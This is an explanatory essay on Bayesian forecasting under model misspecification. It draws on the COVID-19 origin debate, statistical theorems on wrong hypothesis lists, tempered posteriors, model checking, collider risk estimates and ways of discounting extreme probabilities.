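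Weissman looked for bias in the map. If the outbreak began at the market, people with no link to it must have caught the virus, directly or through others, from people with a link. The unlinked cases should therefore tend to live farther from the market than the linked ones, but they lived closer. He took this as a sign that doctors near the market were finding cases that doctors elsewhere missed. Alexander answered that vendors could have infected their neighbours at lunch, while customers came from all over the city and took the virus home. Both patterns would put linked cases farther out even without bias, so the map can't settle whether there was any. In a draft paper, Weissman (2026) argues that several lines of evidence point to an earlier introduction somewhere else.

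Evidence that emerged after the debate has the same problem. Wilf and Deigin told Alexander it was an interesting coincidence that all of it favoured their side. He decided not to update on this, because people who already hold a view nearly always think that new evidence supports it. Bayesian reasoning can justify his decision. If both camps announce only the finds that help them, a helpful announcement is likely under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

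### The two lineages

The earliest samples of the virus fall into two groups, lineages A and B, which differ by two mutations. A matches the closest known bat virus at those two points, but all the confirmed market cases were B. Deigin argued that A spread from a laboratory, mutated into B and then reached the market. Miller argued that both developed in animals and jumped to people separately, B first and A a few days later. Two jumps would be strong evidence for the market, because two separate leaks would be unlikely to surface in the same neighbourhood.

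Miller drew on a genetic analysis that Jonathan Pekar and colleagues published in 2022. They simulated epidemics with one and with two introductions, compared the resulting family trees with the real one, and reported odds of 99:1 in favor of two. A critic then found a mistake in their code. Pekar's team accepted the correction, and the odds fell to 6:1. Weissman says the paper also contains a deep logical error and credits Angus McCowan, a patent expert, with demonstrating it rigorously.

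Pekar's defenders reply that the case for the market doesn't depend on the paper. Lineage B infected about twice as many people as A and was more genetically diverse, which suggests that it began spreading first. Alexander argues that if A did turn into B in humans, this could have happened at the market, with a customer taking A home before a vendor caught B. Some samples seem to be halfway between the lineages, which would point to a single introduction, but Miller attributes most of them to software that filled gaps in incomplete sequences. The market hypothesis can survive with these replies, but the lineages lose most of their value as evidence for it, because a single introduction could have come from either source. In Alexander's table, neither judge gave the split into two lineages any weight, so correcting the paper wouldn't change their totals.

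A reader who knows no biology can still check whether a comparison of this kind holds both models to the same standard. Suppose the real family tree has three notable features, and each model reproduces any one of them a quarter of the time, independently. If the one-introduction model has to match all three, it succeeds once in 64 attempts. If the two-introduction model has to match only two, it succeeds once in 16. The comparison then favours two introductions by 4:1, even though both models reproduce each feature equally often.

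### What the experts concluded

Gelman compared the confident calculations with a 2025 report by the World Health Organization's advisory group. The group describes a natural origin as "currently considered the best supported hypothesis" on the available scientific data, but says the question will remain inconclusive until requests for further information are met or more data appear. Gelman was inclined to go with the report because, he acknowledged, he couldn't judge the virology himself.

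In early 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries, who on the whole also favoured a natural origin. Alexander mentions that critics have found problems with the survey. Around the same time, a group of superforecasters put the probability of a natural origin at 75%. Weissman, however, lists several intelligence agencies, including the FBI and the CIA, that lean at least somewhat towards a leak. He also lists the French National Academy of Medicine, although according to the WHO report the Academy reached no firm conclusion.

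A forecaster using these opinions as evidence has to decide how many independent judgements they contain. The 168 scientists had read many of the same papers, and the superforecasters named the Rootclaim debate as one of ten sources they found especially interesting. Virologists may also be reluctant to blame their own field. Early in the pandemic, some of them privately gave a leak even odds while trying to discourage the idea in public. The intelligence agencies may have secret information, but they may be sharing it with one another. If each scientist's opinion counted 2:1 and all were independent, a large majority would settle the matter, but the survey would add little to the existing studies of the market if most of the scientists were relying on the same few.

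## What happens when every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and gets 55 heads. An observer who is certain that the coin is biased considers only two hypotheses, a 25% or a 75% chance of heads, and starts with even odds. A head is three times as likely under the 75% hypothesis, so each head triples the odds in its favour and each tail divides them by three. The 45 tails cancel 45 of the heads, and the remaining ten heads raise the odds to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. She is now 99.998% sure that the chance of heads is 75%, although the true chance, 50%, is equally far from both hypotheses.

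Like the food inspector, she did the arithmetic correctly, but none of her hypotheses describes the process that produced the data. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. If she had given the fair coin a 1% chance and split the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, the odds after the same 100 tosses would have been about 147:1 in favor of the fair coin over the 75% hypothesis. Her result was not unusual. In about 62% of runs of 100 tosses, a fair coin pushes one of the two false hypotheses above 99% probability, and it is equally likely to be either one.

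In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) analyse a milder version, where the two hypotheses are that a coin has a 40% or a 60% chance of landing heads. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probabilities of both hypotheses are still between 1% and 99% in about 27% of runs. After a million tosses, that falls to fewer than 1% of runs, so false certainty becomes more common as the data accumulate.

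They then replace the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is slightly less wrong than 60% and eventually wins. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has a posterior above 99% in about 15% of runs, and it takes more than 11,600 tosses for that share to fall below 1%. As Yang and Zhu put it, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This overconfidence arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If they are 40% and 42%, the better one wins without the worse one first gaining a high posterior.

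Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian analyses sometimes give near certainty to conflicting evolutionary trees when researchers choose different species or different models of evolution. The first Bayesian calculation of an evolutionary tree, for five species of great apes, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Probabilities this high became so common that biologists often report the probability of a branch only if it is below 100%.

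### When the truth is on the list

Someone whose list of hypotheses includes the truth has much better prospects. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) summarises the main results. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that such a person can be certain in advance that her posterior will converge on the truth, provided the data can identify it. However, this certainty is relative to her own prior. If she considers every possible bias of a coin from 0% to 100%, each exact value has a prior probability of zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that her posterior will converge on the true value.

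Lorraine Schwartz closed most of this gap in 1965. Her result holds whichever hypothesis on the list is true, provided the prior puts some probability close to every hypothesis and not too much on hypotheses flexible enough to fit anything. These conditions matter because even very natural priors can fail when the list is rich enough, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman later showed.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events are impossible and see the same growing body of evidence, their predictions will eventually be almost identical, however different their priors were. Bayesians often cite this "merging of opinions" to answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary.

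But people can also come to agree on something false. Suppose a second observer of the coin shares the first one's list of hypotheses but starts at 9:1 in favour of the 25% hypothesis. After the same tosses, he favours the 75% hypothesis by 6,561:1. The two now agree almost perfectly, because they left out the same possibility.

Forecasters cannot tell from their calculations that every hypothesis is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that a Bayesian whose hypotheses omit the truth still believes that Doob's theorem applies, and assigns zero probability to the data that would lead her astray.

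### The closest wrong model

To describe what happens when the list is wrong, statisticians need a measure of how wrong each hypothesis is. They usually choose the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true process and Q is a hypothesis, it is

D(P, Q) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome) × log₂ [P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

A hypothesis's divergence from the truth is the average number of bits of evidence that one observation provides for the truth over the hypothesis. If a coin is fair, the hypothesis that it lands heads 75% of the time has a divergence of ½ × log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.21 bits per toss. The 25% hypothesis has the same divergence, while a 60% hypothesis has a divergence of only 0.03 bits. The divergence is zero only if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability.

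In 1966, Robert Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. After n observations, roughly,

posterior of Q ∝ prior of Q × 2^(−n × (D − D_min))

where D_min is the divergence of the best hypothesis on the list. The formula depends only on how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one. Suppose one forecaster's two hypotheses have divergences of 0 and 0.1 bits, and another's have 0.5 and 0.6. After 100 observations, both forecasters will typically favour the better hypothesis by about 1,000:1, although only the first has found the truth. If two hypotheses tie, as in the coin example, the posterior can swing between them forever.

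The wrong model closest to the truth may still predict well. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that in a large family of standard models, this closest model has the correct mean. For example, someone who fits a bell curve to data of another shape will still learn the right average and standard deviation, which may be all they need.

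The same person could be badly wrong about rare events. On a bell curve, results more than six standard deviations from the mean occur about once in 500 million cases. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, compare this with the worst possible distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, where results at least that far out occur once in 36 cases. They admit the comparison is almost perversely extreme, since a modest amount of data would reveal such an odd shape. It is much harder to detect a curve that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails, where the catastrophes lie.

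Even when the estimate is right, the stated uncertainty around it can be wrong. Suppose a pollster assumes that polling errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, when it is really 2. Her estimate will settle on the true level of support, but her 95% intervals will be half as wide as they should be and will contain the true level only 67% of the time. More polls will shrink the intervals and the real error at the same rate, so the share stays at 67%. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved a general version of this in 2012, and Wu and Martin stress that the share of intervals containing the true value can be arbitrarily far below the stated share.

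According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a wrong likelihood is usually a worse problem than a wrong prior. This is because, in models with a limited number of parameters, the prior's influence fades as data come in, while the effect of a misspecified likelihood generally persists.

### Data that depend on the past

Berk assumed that observations are independent, like coin tosses, but observations of wars and economies are not. Shalizi extended the result to data in which later events depend on earlier ones in complicated ways. His main condition is that each hypothesis's average performance per observation approaches a fixed value in the long run, which is a strong assumption when the rules keep changing. The prior must also suit the process that generates the data, which nobody can check without knowing that process.

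In his example, a source produces 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next digit from a fixed window of preceding digits. All the hypotheses are wrong, because once a run of 1s is longer than the window, the digits in the window no longer show whether the run so far is odd or even. Longer windows do better, so the posterior keeps shifting toward them. It never settles on any one hypothesis, but the predictions get closer and closer to the correct ones.

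Where the list can't approach the truth in this way, Shalizi's result implies a limit on the error. The predicted probability of the next event will eventually be within √D_min of the correct one, with D_min measured in natural-log units instead of bits. For the coin, the limit is 38 percentage points and the actual error is 25. A forecaster can't calculate the limit for her own case because she would need to know the true process.

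### False certainty in published research

These failures also occur in real research. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a comparison by the economists Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters of nine versions of their model of the economy, which is the usual starting point for the models central banks use. One version had received a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling stretches of the original series, and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of the data sets, one version exceeded 99%, but which version did so varied among five of the nine. Smets and Wouters don't seem to have believed the 99% either, because they spent the rest of their article on the basic version, which had received 1%.

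Oelrich and colleagues found the same pattern in a brain-scanning study of how people process speech. The published analysis gave a 100% probability that one particular region, out of three candidates, receives the sound. When they resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable share of the samples conclusively supported a different region, and few gave weak or inconclusive results.

They also found that, for a standard type of statistical model, the odds swing more from one sample to the next when the models describe the world in very different ways, when each is complex in its own way, and when the models underestimate how variable the data are. A short list of widely separated models is therefore especially risky, and forecasters produce such a list when they write down two or three contrasting scenarios.

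Filling in the gaps between the hypotheses helps. If the observer of the coin had considered every bias from 0% to 100% equally likely, her 55 heads would have given an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 64%. She would have been unsure, and her interval would have contained the true bias.

### When updating misses the best model

Berk's result depends on technical conditions, and updating can miss even the closest model when those conditions fail. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrated this with curves fitted to simulated data. The true relationship was a flat line at zero. About half of the 100 points were scattered around the line with random noise, and the rest all lay at a single spot exactly on it. The models ranged from a flat line to curves with about 50 bends, and in every model the noise was equal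 everywhere.

The flat line was the best model on the list by every relevant measure and had a substantial prior, but the posterior favoured complicated curves that fit the noise. The points that lay exactly on the line caused the problem, even though they seemed the easiest to explain. Without them, Bayesian updating worked very well.

This happened because a blend of many curves can imitate uneven noise, which no single curve can do. If the curves agree at one spot and spread apart elsewhere, the blend makes a confident prediction at that spot and vaguer ones elsewhere. The blend gave the observed data a higher probability than the flat line did, so updating favored it. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayesian updating is fine for someone who only wants to assign high probabilities to what happens. It did badly at predicting the average value at each point, which is what most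 people want from a fitted curve.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, four variables affected the outcome and dozens of others didn't. When the model was correct, it made no difference whether there were 50 candidate variables or 100. When the noise was uneven, which made the model wrong, the Bayesian predictions were poor and the analysis understated their errors. The predictions recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. Several non-Bayesian methods also did badly, so the experiments don't show that those methods are better than Bayesian ones.

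Sometimes a Bayesian never recovers, as Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for an infinite list of rules that answer yes-or-no questions. In one version of their problem, one good rule is wrong 20% of the time. Every other rule gets the easy 28% of cases right and guesses on the rest, so it is wrong 36% of the time. Because there are infinitely many guessers, there is always one that has been right every time so far. Its prior is low because it comes far down the list, but not low enough to offset its perfect record. It soon makes a mistake, but by then another guesser has a perfect record. The Bayesian's error rate can therefore stay close to 36% however much data she collects, while a simple non-Bayesian method gets down to 20%.

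The model rests on a subtly mistaken assumption, that any given rule is as likely to err on one case as on another, when some cases are harder than others. Anyone who picks the best of thousands of market commentators by their records, without asking which of their calls were easy, makes a similar mistake.

### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues found that, for quantities measured on a continuous scale, a very slight change in the model can change the conclusion to almost anything. Two people can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions even if their models are as close as you like by a standard measure of distance.

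In their example, an analyst wants to estimate the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and makes one very precise measurement, 0.5. Her model has a parameter, θ, and the average is near 0 at the low end of θ's range and near 1 at the high end. After the measurement, she estimates the average at 0.5. A colleague uses the same model with one change. He makes results in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely unless θ is above 0.999. The interval is so narrow that the two models agree about nearly everything else. But the measurement fell inside it, so he concludes that θ is almost certainly above 0.999 and that the average is close to 1.

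One objection is that nobody would use the second model, because someone could only have built it after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that this would rule out all Bayesian sensitivity analysis, which always looks for the worst case given the data. Another objection is that the altered model makes the observed data absurdly improbable. They therefore considered only models that give the data a probability within a factor of α of some reference value. In one example, the largest possible probability for a claim rises from 50% before the data to 80% afterwards if α is 2, and to 99% if α is 10.

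These figures follow from Bayes' rule. If two models can each be off by a factor of 2, in opposite directions, the likelihood ratio between them can reach 4, which turns even odds into 80%. With α equal to 1, no data could change the odds. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that a method that can learn from data must also be sensitive to errors in the model.

The objections succeed against the more dramatic theorem, which shows what an adversary could do to an analyst. Honest modellers have no reason to put a gap exactly where the data will fall. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that worst cases aren't the only measure of robustness, and that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with coins. Small changes to a model can also fix it, as the 1% for the fair coin did.

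The result about factors is more worrying for forecasters, because the errors multiply. If the probability of each clue could be wrong by 10% in either direction, twenty clues could move even odds to 45:1 without any real evidence, but only if all the errors went in the same direction. Independent errors would mostly cancel out, but an analyst who favours one side may well make errors that mostly support it.

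### Tempering and other losses

The simplest repair is to give the data less weight. To compute a tempered posterior, the analyst raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With w = 0.1, the coin odds of 59,049:1 become 3:1. For the pollster who underestimated the errors in polls, w = ¼ doubles the width of her intervals, which makes them correct. Forecasters do something similar by hand when they move their likelihood ratios towards 1.

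Tempering can't add a missing hypothesis. The observer of the coin still has only two hypotheses, both false, and with 100 times as many tosses she would typically become as certain of one of them as before.

She also needs a way to choose w. Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and picks the w whose posteriors best predict each next observation. In the curve-fitting example it chose about 0.4, which made the predictions good again. In the main experiments it did far better than standard updating when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when the model was right. Wu and Martin compared it with three other methods, one of which adjusts w until the intervals contain the right value as often as they should in resampled data. That method tended to give the most trustworthy intervals. All four methods worked in some of their examples, but in others the model was too wrong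 for any of them to work. Jewson adds that one value of w generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

A more radical repair changes how the analyst measures how well a hypothesis fits the data. Ordinary updating penalises a hypothesis by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. One freak observation can therefore outweigh all the others. If nine instruments read 10 and a faulty one reads 100, an analyst who assumes normally distributed errors will estimate about 19. If she uses a penalty that stops growing for distant readings, her estimate will stay close to 10.

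Jewson explains why statisticians may still call this Bayesian. The ordinary posterior is also the set of beliefs that best balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior. This description doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, and it still works if the analyst replaces the logarithmic penalty with another. But when the model is wrong, the best hypothesis depends on the penalty, so she has to decide which errors matter to her. She must also choose the scale of the penalty, because doubling it makes the posterior more concentrated with no extra data.

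Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving and does not recommend any single fix. He writes that a better model would remove many of these problems, but that even very complex models may be misspecified.

### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi recommend testing the model directly. An analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate new data, and checks how the simulations differ from the real data. The 75% hypothesis fails this test badly, since a coin with that bias would give 55 heads or fewer only about once in 90,000 runs of 100 tosses. The 25% hypothesis does at least as badly. The observer can reject both without having thought of a fair coin.

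They place this step outside Bayesian updating. They compare the calculation to an employee who follows instructions exactly and is certain that one of the listed hypotheses is completely true. The scientist is the employer, who knows that the list is wrong and has to check the work. Physicists were in this position around 1900, when they had found enough anomalies to know that Newton's physics had serious problems but didn't yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

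Gelman used the approach to study how income affects American votes. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed that this was wrong. When Gelman's team let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model didn't fit either, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

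Unlike a catch-all hypothesis, a check of this kind gives the analyst a definite procedure, but it has limits. With enough data, every model will fail some test, so she has to ask whether the failure affects the conclusion she cares about. Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is sound unless the test would probably have exposed a serious error.

### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that could happen. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some matters entirely open. For example, a hypothesis about a coin might specify only that each toss has between a 40% and 60% chance of heads, and allow the chance to change in any way from toss to toss within that range. A fair coin fits this description, and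 so do countless processes that nobody has thought of.

The reasoner then judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. She would pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for one that pays $1 on tails. She gives up the single number that Cox's theorem assumes, but gains guarantees that don't require a complete description of the world. The truth must still lie within one of her sets. Wider sets are more likely to contain it, but they also make her turn down more good bets. The theory is about ideal agents and doesn't tell a forecaster how wide to make the sets.

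### From statistical models to informal judgement

The theorems assume a very large amount of data and a fixed list of hypotheses, each of which gives a definite probability to every possible observation. Someone forecasting a war has none of these. She estimates likelihood ratios only for the clues she notices, perhaps a dozen, and she can add a hypothesis at any time. She therefore can't rely on Doob's theorem to lead her to the truth, or even on Berk's to lead her to the closest approximation to it. The pollster's problem of intervals that stay too narrow has no exact counterpart here either, because nobody will repeat the war.

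The coin example carries over much better, because it needs only two wrong hypotheses and a modest number of clues. In the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, for example, the debaters' largest ratios compared just two broad explanations.

Unlike a computer program, an informal forecaster can doubt her list of hypotheses whenever she likes, because she is both the employee and the employer in Gelman and Shalizi's comparison. But she can't simulate thousands of data sets from a story about a general's intentions, as a program can from a model. Asking whether the exact evidence was improbable doesn't help her either, because any detailed run of events is improbable under every hypothesis, just as any exact sequence of 100 coin tosses is.

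As a rough check, she can write down her predictions in advance. Suppose she lists twenty signs, each of which she thinks has an 80% chance of appearing if an invasion is coming and a 20% chance if the general is bluffing. Eleven appear and nine don't. Each sign that appears favours an invasion by 4:1 and each missing one favours a bluff by 4:1, so together they favour an invasion by 16:1. But an invasion should have produced about sixteen signs. If the signs are independent, an invasion would produce eleven or fewer only 1% of the time, and a bluff would produce eleven or more even less often. Perhaps the general hasn't decided yet, which wasn't on her list of hypotheses. Or perhaps the signs tend to appear and disappear together, in which case eleven is less surprising and 16:1 overstates the evidence for an invasion.

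## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A forecaster may suspect that her model is wrong, be unable to say how, and still have to give a number. One way to do so is to treat "my argument is sound" as another uncertain claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend this for catastrophes that scientists have calculated to be extremely unlikely. Such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

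P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an engineer calculates a risk of one in a billion. A colleague thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineer's argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, and the calculated risk adds only one in a billion. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the engineer's figure. In Ord and colleagues' example, the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which makes the total one in a million.

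The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. If the engineer had calculated a 10% risk, and the colleague thought a flaw would make it 50%, the total would be 10.04%.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modelling error. They understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

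To estimate how common such errors are, Ord and colleagues start from retractions of biomedical papers. One analysis suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Physicists may be more careful than biomedical researchers or hospital staff, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more careful.

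Their main test case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American collider, the RHIC, put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. With a corrected argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so correcting this flaw did not reveal a danger.

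Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, gave an even smaller figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an overall credence. Mangano's published case is stronger than the number because it has several layers. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once, and if they did not, old stars bombarded by cosmic rays should already have collapsed. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would have a 1 in a billion chance of all being flawed. But Mangano's arguments share some physics, so a mistake there could undermine more than one of them.

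### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Allowing for error nearly always raises a tiny probability. The true risk could also be lower than the calculated one, but a calculated risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers a probability close to 100%.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander explains that when an argument fails, the probability should return to what it would have been without it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and a forecaster who has no other information. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, and would have said 50% without it, her credence should be 99.5%. An argument she trusts 99% can therefore make a claim at most a hundred times less probable, however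 extreme the number it produces.

Alexander makes an exception for lotteries. Bob's chance of winning a fair draw among a billion people is one in a billion, and nobody needs to raise it in case they have misunderstood the lottery. The draw may be rigged, but there is no reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favour. The tiny probability here is the starting point rather than the result of an argument.

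The same test applies to the collider. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the theory that led physicists to suggest tiny black holes might form also predicts that they evaporate. If the theory is wrong, most likely no black holes form at all. The risk if the argument is flawed may therefore be very small too, and it is the hardest number to estimate in Ord and colleagues' formula. They accept this, but would want a substantive argument before setting it very low.

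Finding what a model left out and adding it sometimes works better than making a general allowance for error. Andrew Gelman gives the example of a published estimate that put the chance of a tied presidential election at roughly 10⁻⁹⁰. The estimate was absurdly low because the calculation treated votes as tosses of a coin whose bias was known exactly. If the model instead includes uncertainty about the vote share, with a forecast of 52% for one candidate and a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of an exact tie among 130 million voters is about one in 11 million.

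### Discounting extreme odds

Saar Wilf, who lost the debate on the origin of COVID-19, applies this reasoning to single pieces of evidence. In his example, a prosecutor tells a court that a random person's DNA would match the sample from the crime scene with a probability of one in a billion. But an innocent suspect could also match because the laboratory made a mistake, because someone framed him, or because someone else carried an object of his to the scene. If a guilty suspect is certain to match, then very nearly

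likelihood ratio = 1 / (chance of a coincidental match + chance of a false match)

If the chance of a false match is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio falls from a billion to just under 1,000. Suppose the police found the suspect by searching a database and have almost no other evidence, so the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000. The match raises those odds only to about even, whereas the prosecutor's figure would have raised them to a million to one.

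A better test that cut the chance of coincidence to one in a trillion would hardly change the ratio, because the false matches would remain. By contrast, tempering the likelihoods by raising both uncorrected ratios to the power of one third would give 1,000 for the first test and 10,000 for the second.

False DNA matches do happen. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the attacker's DNA from the victim's, and the mixture looked like Durham's. He left prison in 1997 after further tests excluded him. Repeating the original test might not have revealed the error, because an analyst can misread the same mixture twice.

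In a debate, an advocate who makes their figures less extreme to allow for model error is at a disadvantage if the other side does not. Wilf (2024) complained of this in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, suggesting that when the judges could not decide who was right on a point, they settled on something like an average of the two sides' figures, which favoured the side with the more extreme ones.

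### How large the discount should be

There is good evidence that most people should be less certain. Alexander cites experiments in which people answered true-or-false questions and said how confident they were. Those who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time.

In 2015 a commenter put the probability of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. Alexander answered that someone whose confidence was justified at that level could fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions about technology and expect only one mistake. He also named possibilities the commenter might have overlooked. For example, if there is a 10% chance that most of the difficulty lies in building something as capable as a rat's brain, and a 10% chance that researchers will manage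 that within the century, this route alone makes the probability 1 in 100. The commenter could reject either number, but to keep his estimate he would need to be extraordinarily sure that it was wrong.

Caution can also produce very inaccurate forecasts. Alexander asks readers to imagine 100 ways in which the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, such as an explosion of the sun, an asteroid or an alien attack. Anyone would normally dismiss each with near certainty. But a person who worries about overconfidence might decide never to be more than 99% sure of anything, and so give each possibility a 1% chance. If she treats them as independent, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she would conclude that the sun probably won't rise.

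She has made the same allowance for error 100 times. She should instead make it once, for her whole understanding of astronomy, and then estimate the risk without relying on astronomy. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her astronomy is wrong. People have seen the sun rise every day for at least 5,000 years, and from that record alone, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that it will fail to rise tomorrow. The chance that her astronomy is wrong therefore adds about one in 180 million to the risk.

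Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, gives another reason a ban on low probabilities can't work. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1, so nobody can give at least 1% to each of 200 rival outcomes. *Advancing Certainty*, a LessWrong post, argues that aspiring rationalists fear overconfidence so much that they overcorrect. Some do seem to treat a low probability as a fault in itself. Discounting a forecast to allow for error is a claim about how often people go wrong in that kind of reasoning, and it needs evidence.

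Wilf suggests looking for the most likely way an extreme figure could be wrong, and using the probability of that error. This works for DNA, where laboratories can measure their error rates. It was less helpful for the Wuhan market, because Alexander couldn't think of a good reason why the 1 in 10,000 figure might be wrong, and didn't know whether to change it to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.

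A forecaster's own record can justify only limited confidence. If she has made 300 near-certain forecasts and all of them came true, she can be fairly confident that she is wrong less than 1% of the time, because someone with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance of such a run. To support an error rate of one in a million in the same way, she would need about three million correct forecasts. In subjects such as war, where she will never have thousands of comparable cases, her record can't justify a probability more extreme than about 99%. She needs a base rate or a well-tested theory to go further.

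### Weighting several models

Karnofsky, who had to compare charities using very rough calculations, proposed a different correction. He compares a bet that pays $100 on a fair coin flip with one that pays $100 if a business he knows little about goes public. He guesses that the business has a 60% chance of going public, then lowers that to 50% to be cautious. Both bets then have an expected value of $50, but he thinks the estimate for the business should count for less.

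It counts for less because a person nearly always has other ways to judge a decision. If only a third of Karnofsky's past investments had succeeded, this record would be a second model, and it should worry him much more about the business than about the coin. For each model, he asks how far its estimate might move if he were better informed and could correct its faults. The standard deviation of that possible movement is the model's uncertainty. He then weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

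combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two estimates and u₁ and u₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose a detailed calculation puts a project's value at 100, with a standard deviation of 50, while experience of similar projects suggests a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 10. The weights are 1/2,500 and 1/100, so experience gets 25 times as much weight as the calculation. The combined estimate is 100/26, or about 3.8.

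The formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the two models' errors are uncorrelated, and both assumptions matter. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, the calculation would deserve no weight and the answer would be 0. With a correlation of 0.5, the answer would be −7, which is below both estimates. This is correct because when two models tend to err in the same direction and the rough one gives a very high value, the more accurate one is probably somewhat too high.

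Assuming normal distributions causes trouble when the models disagree strongly. If the calculation had valued the project at 1,000 with the same standard deviation, the formula would give a combined estimate of 38. The standard deviation of that estimate would still be just under 10, even though the two models are about 20 standard deviations apart. A sensible person would conclude that at least one of the models was wrong. Karnofsky's worked example uses distributions with much fatter tails, where extreme values are more common. He reports that the general pattern holds and the more uncertain model still counts for less, but he had to use medians because the fat tails made the averages unrealistically high.

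Karnofsky says he is "not at all confident" in the model and calls it an attempt to clarify his thinking. Its main weakness is that somebody has to guess the standard deviations. A person who doubts a calculation can give it a standard deviation of 50 or 500 and get almost any answer between the two estimates. But she has to state her doubt as a number, which others can dispute. Karnofsky also used the model to explain why he would refuse Pascal's mugging without claiming to know that the promised reward was almost impossible.

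### Pooling forecasts

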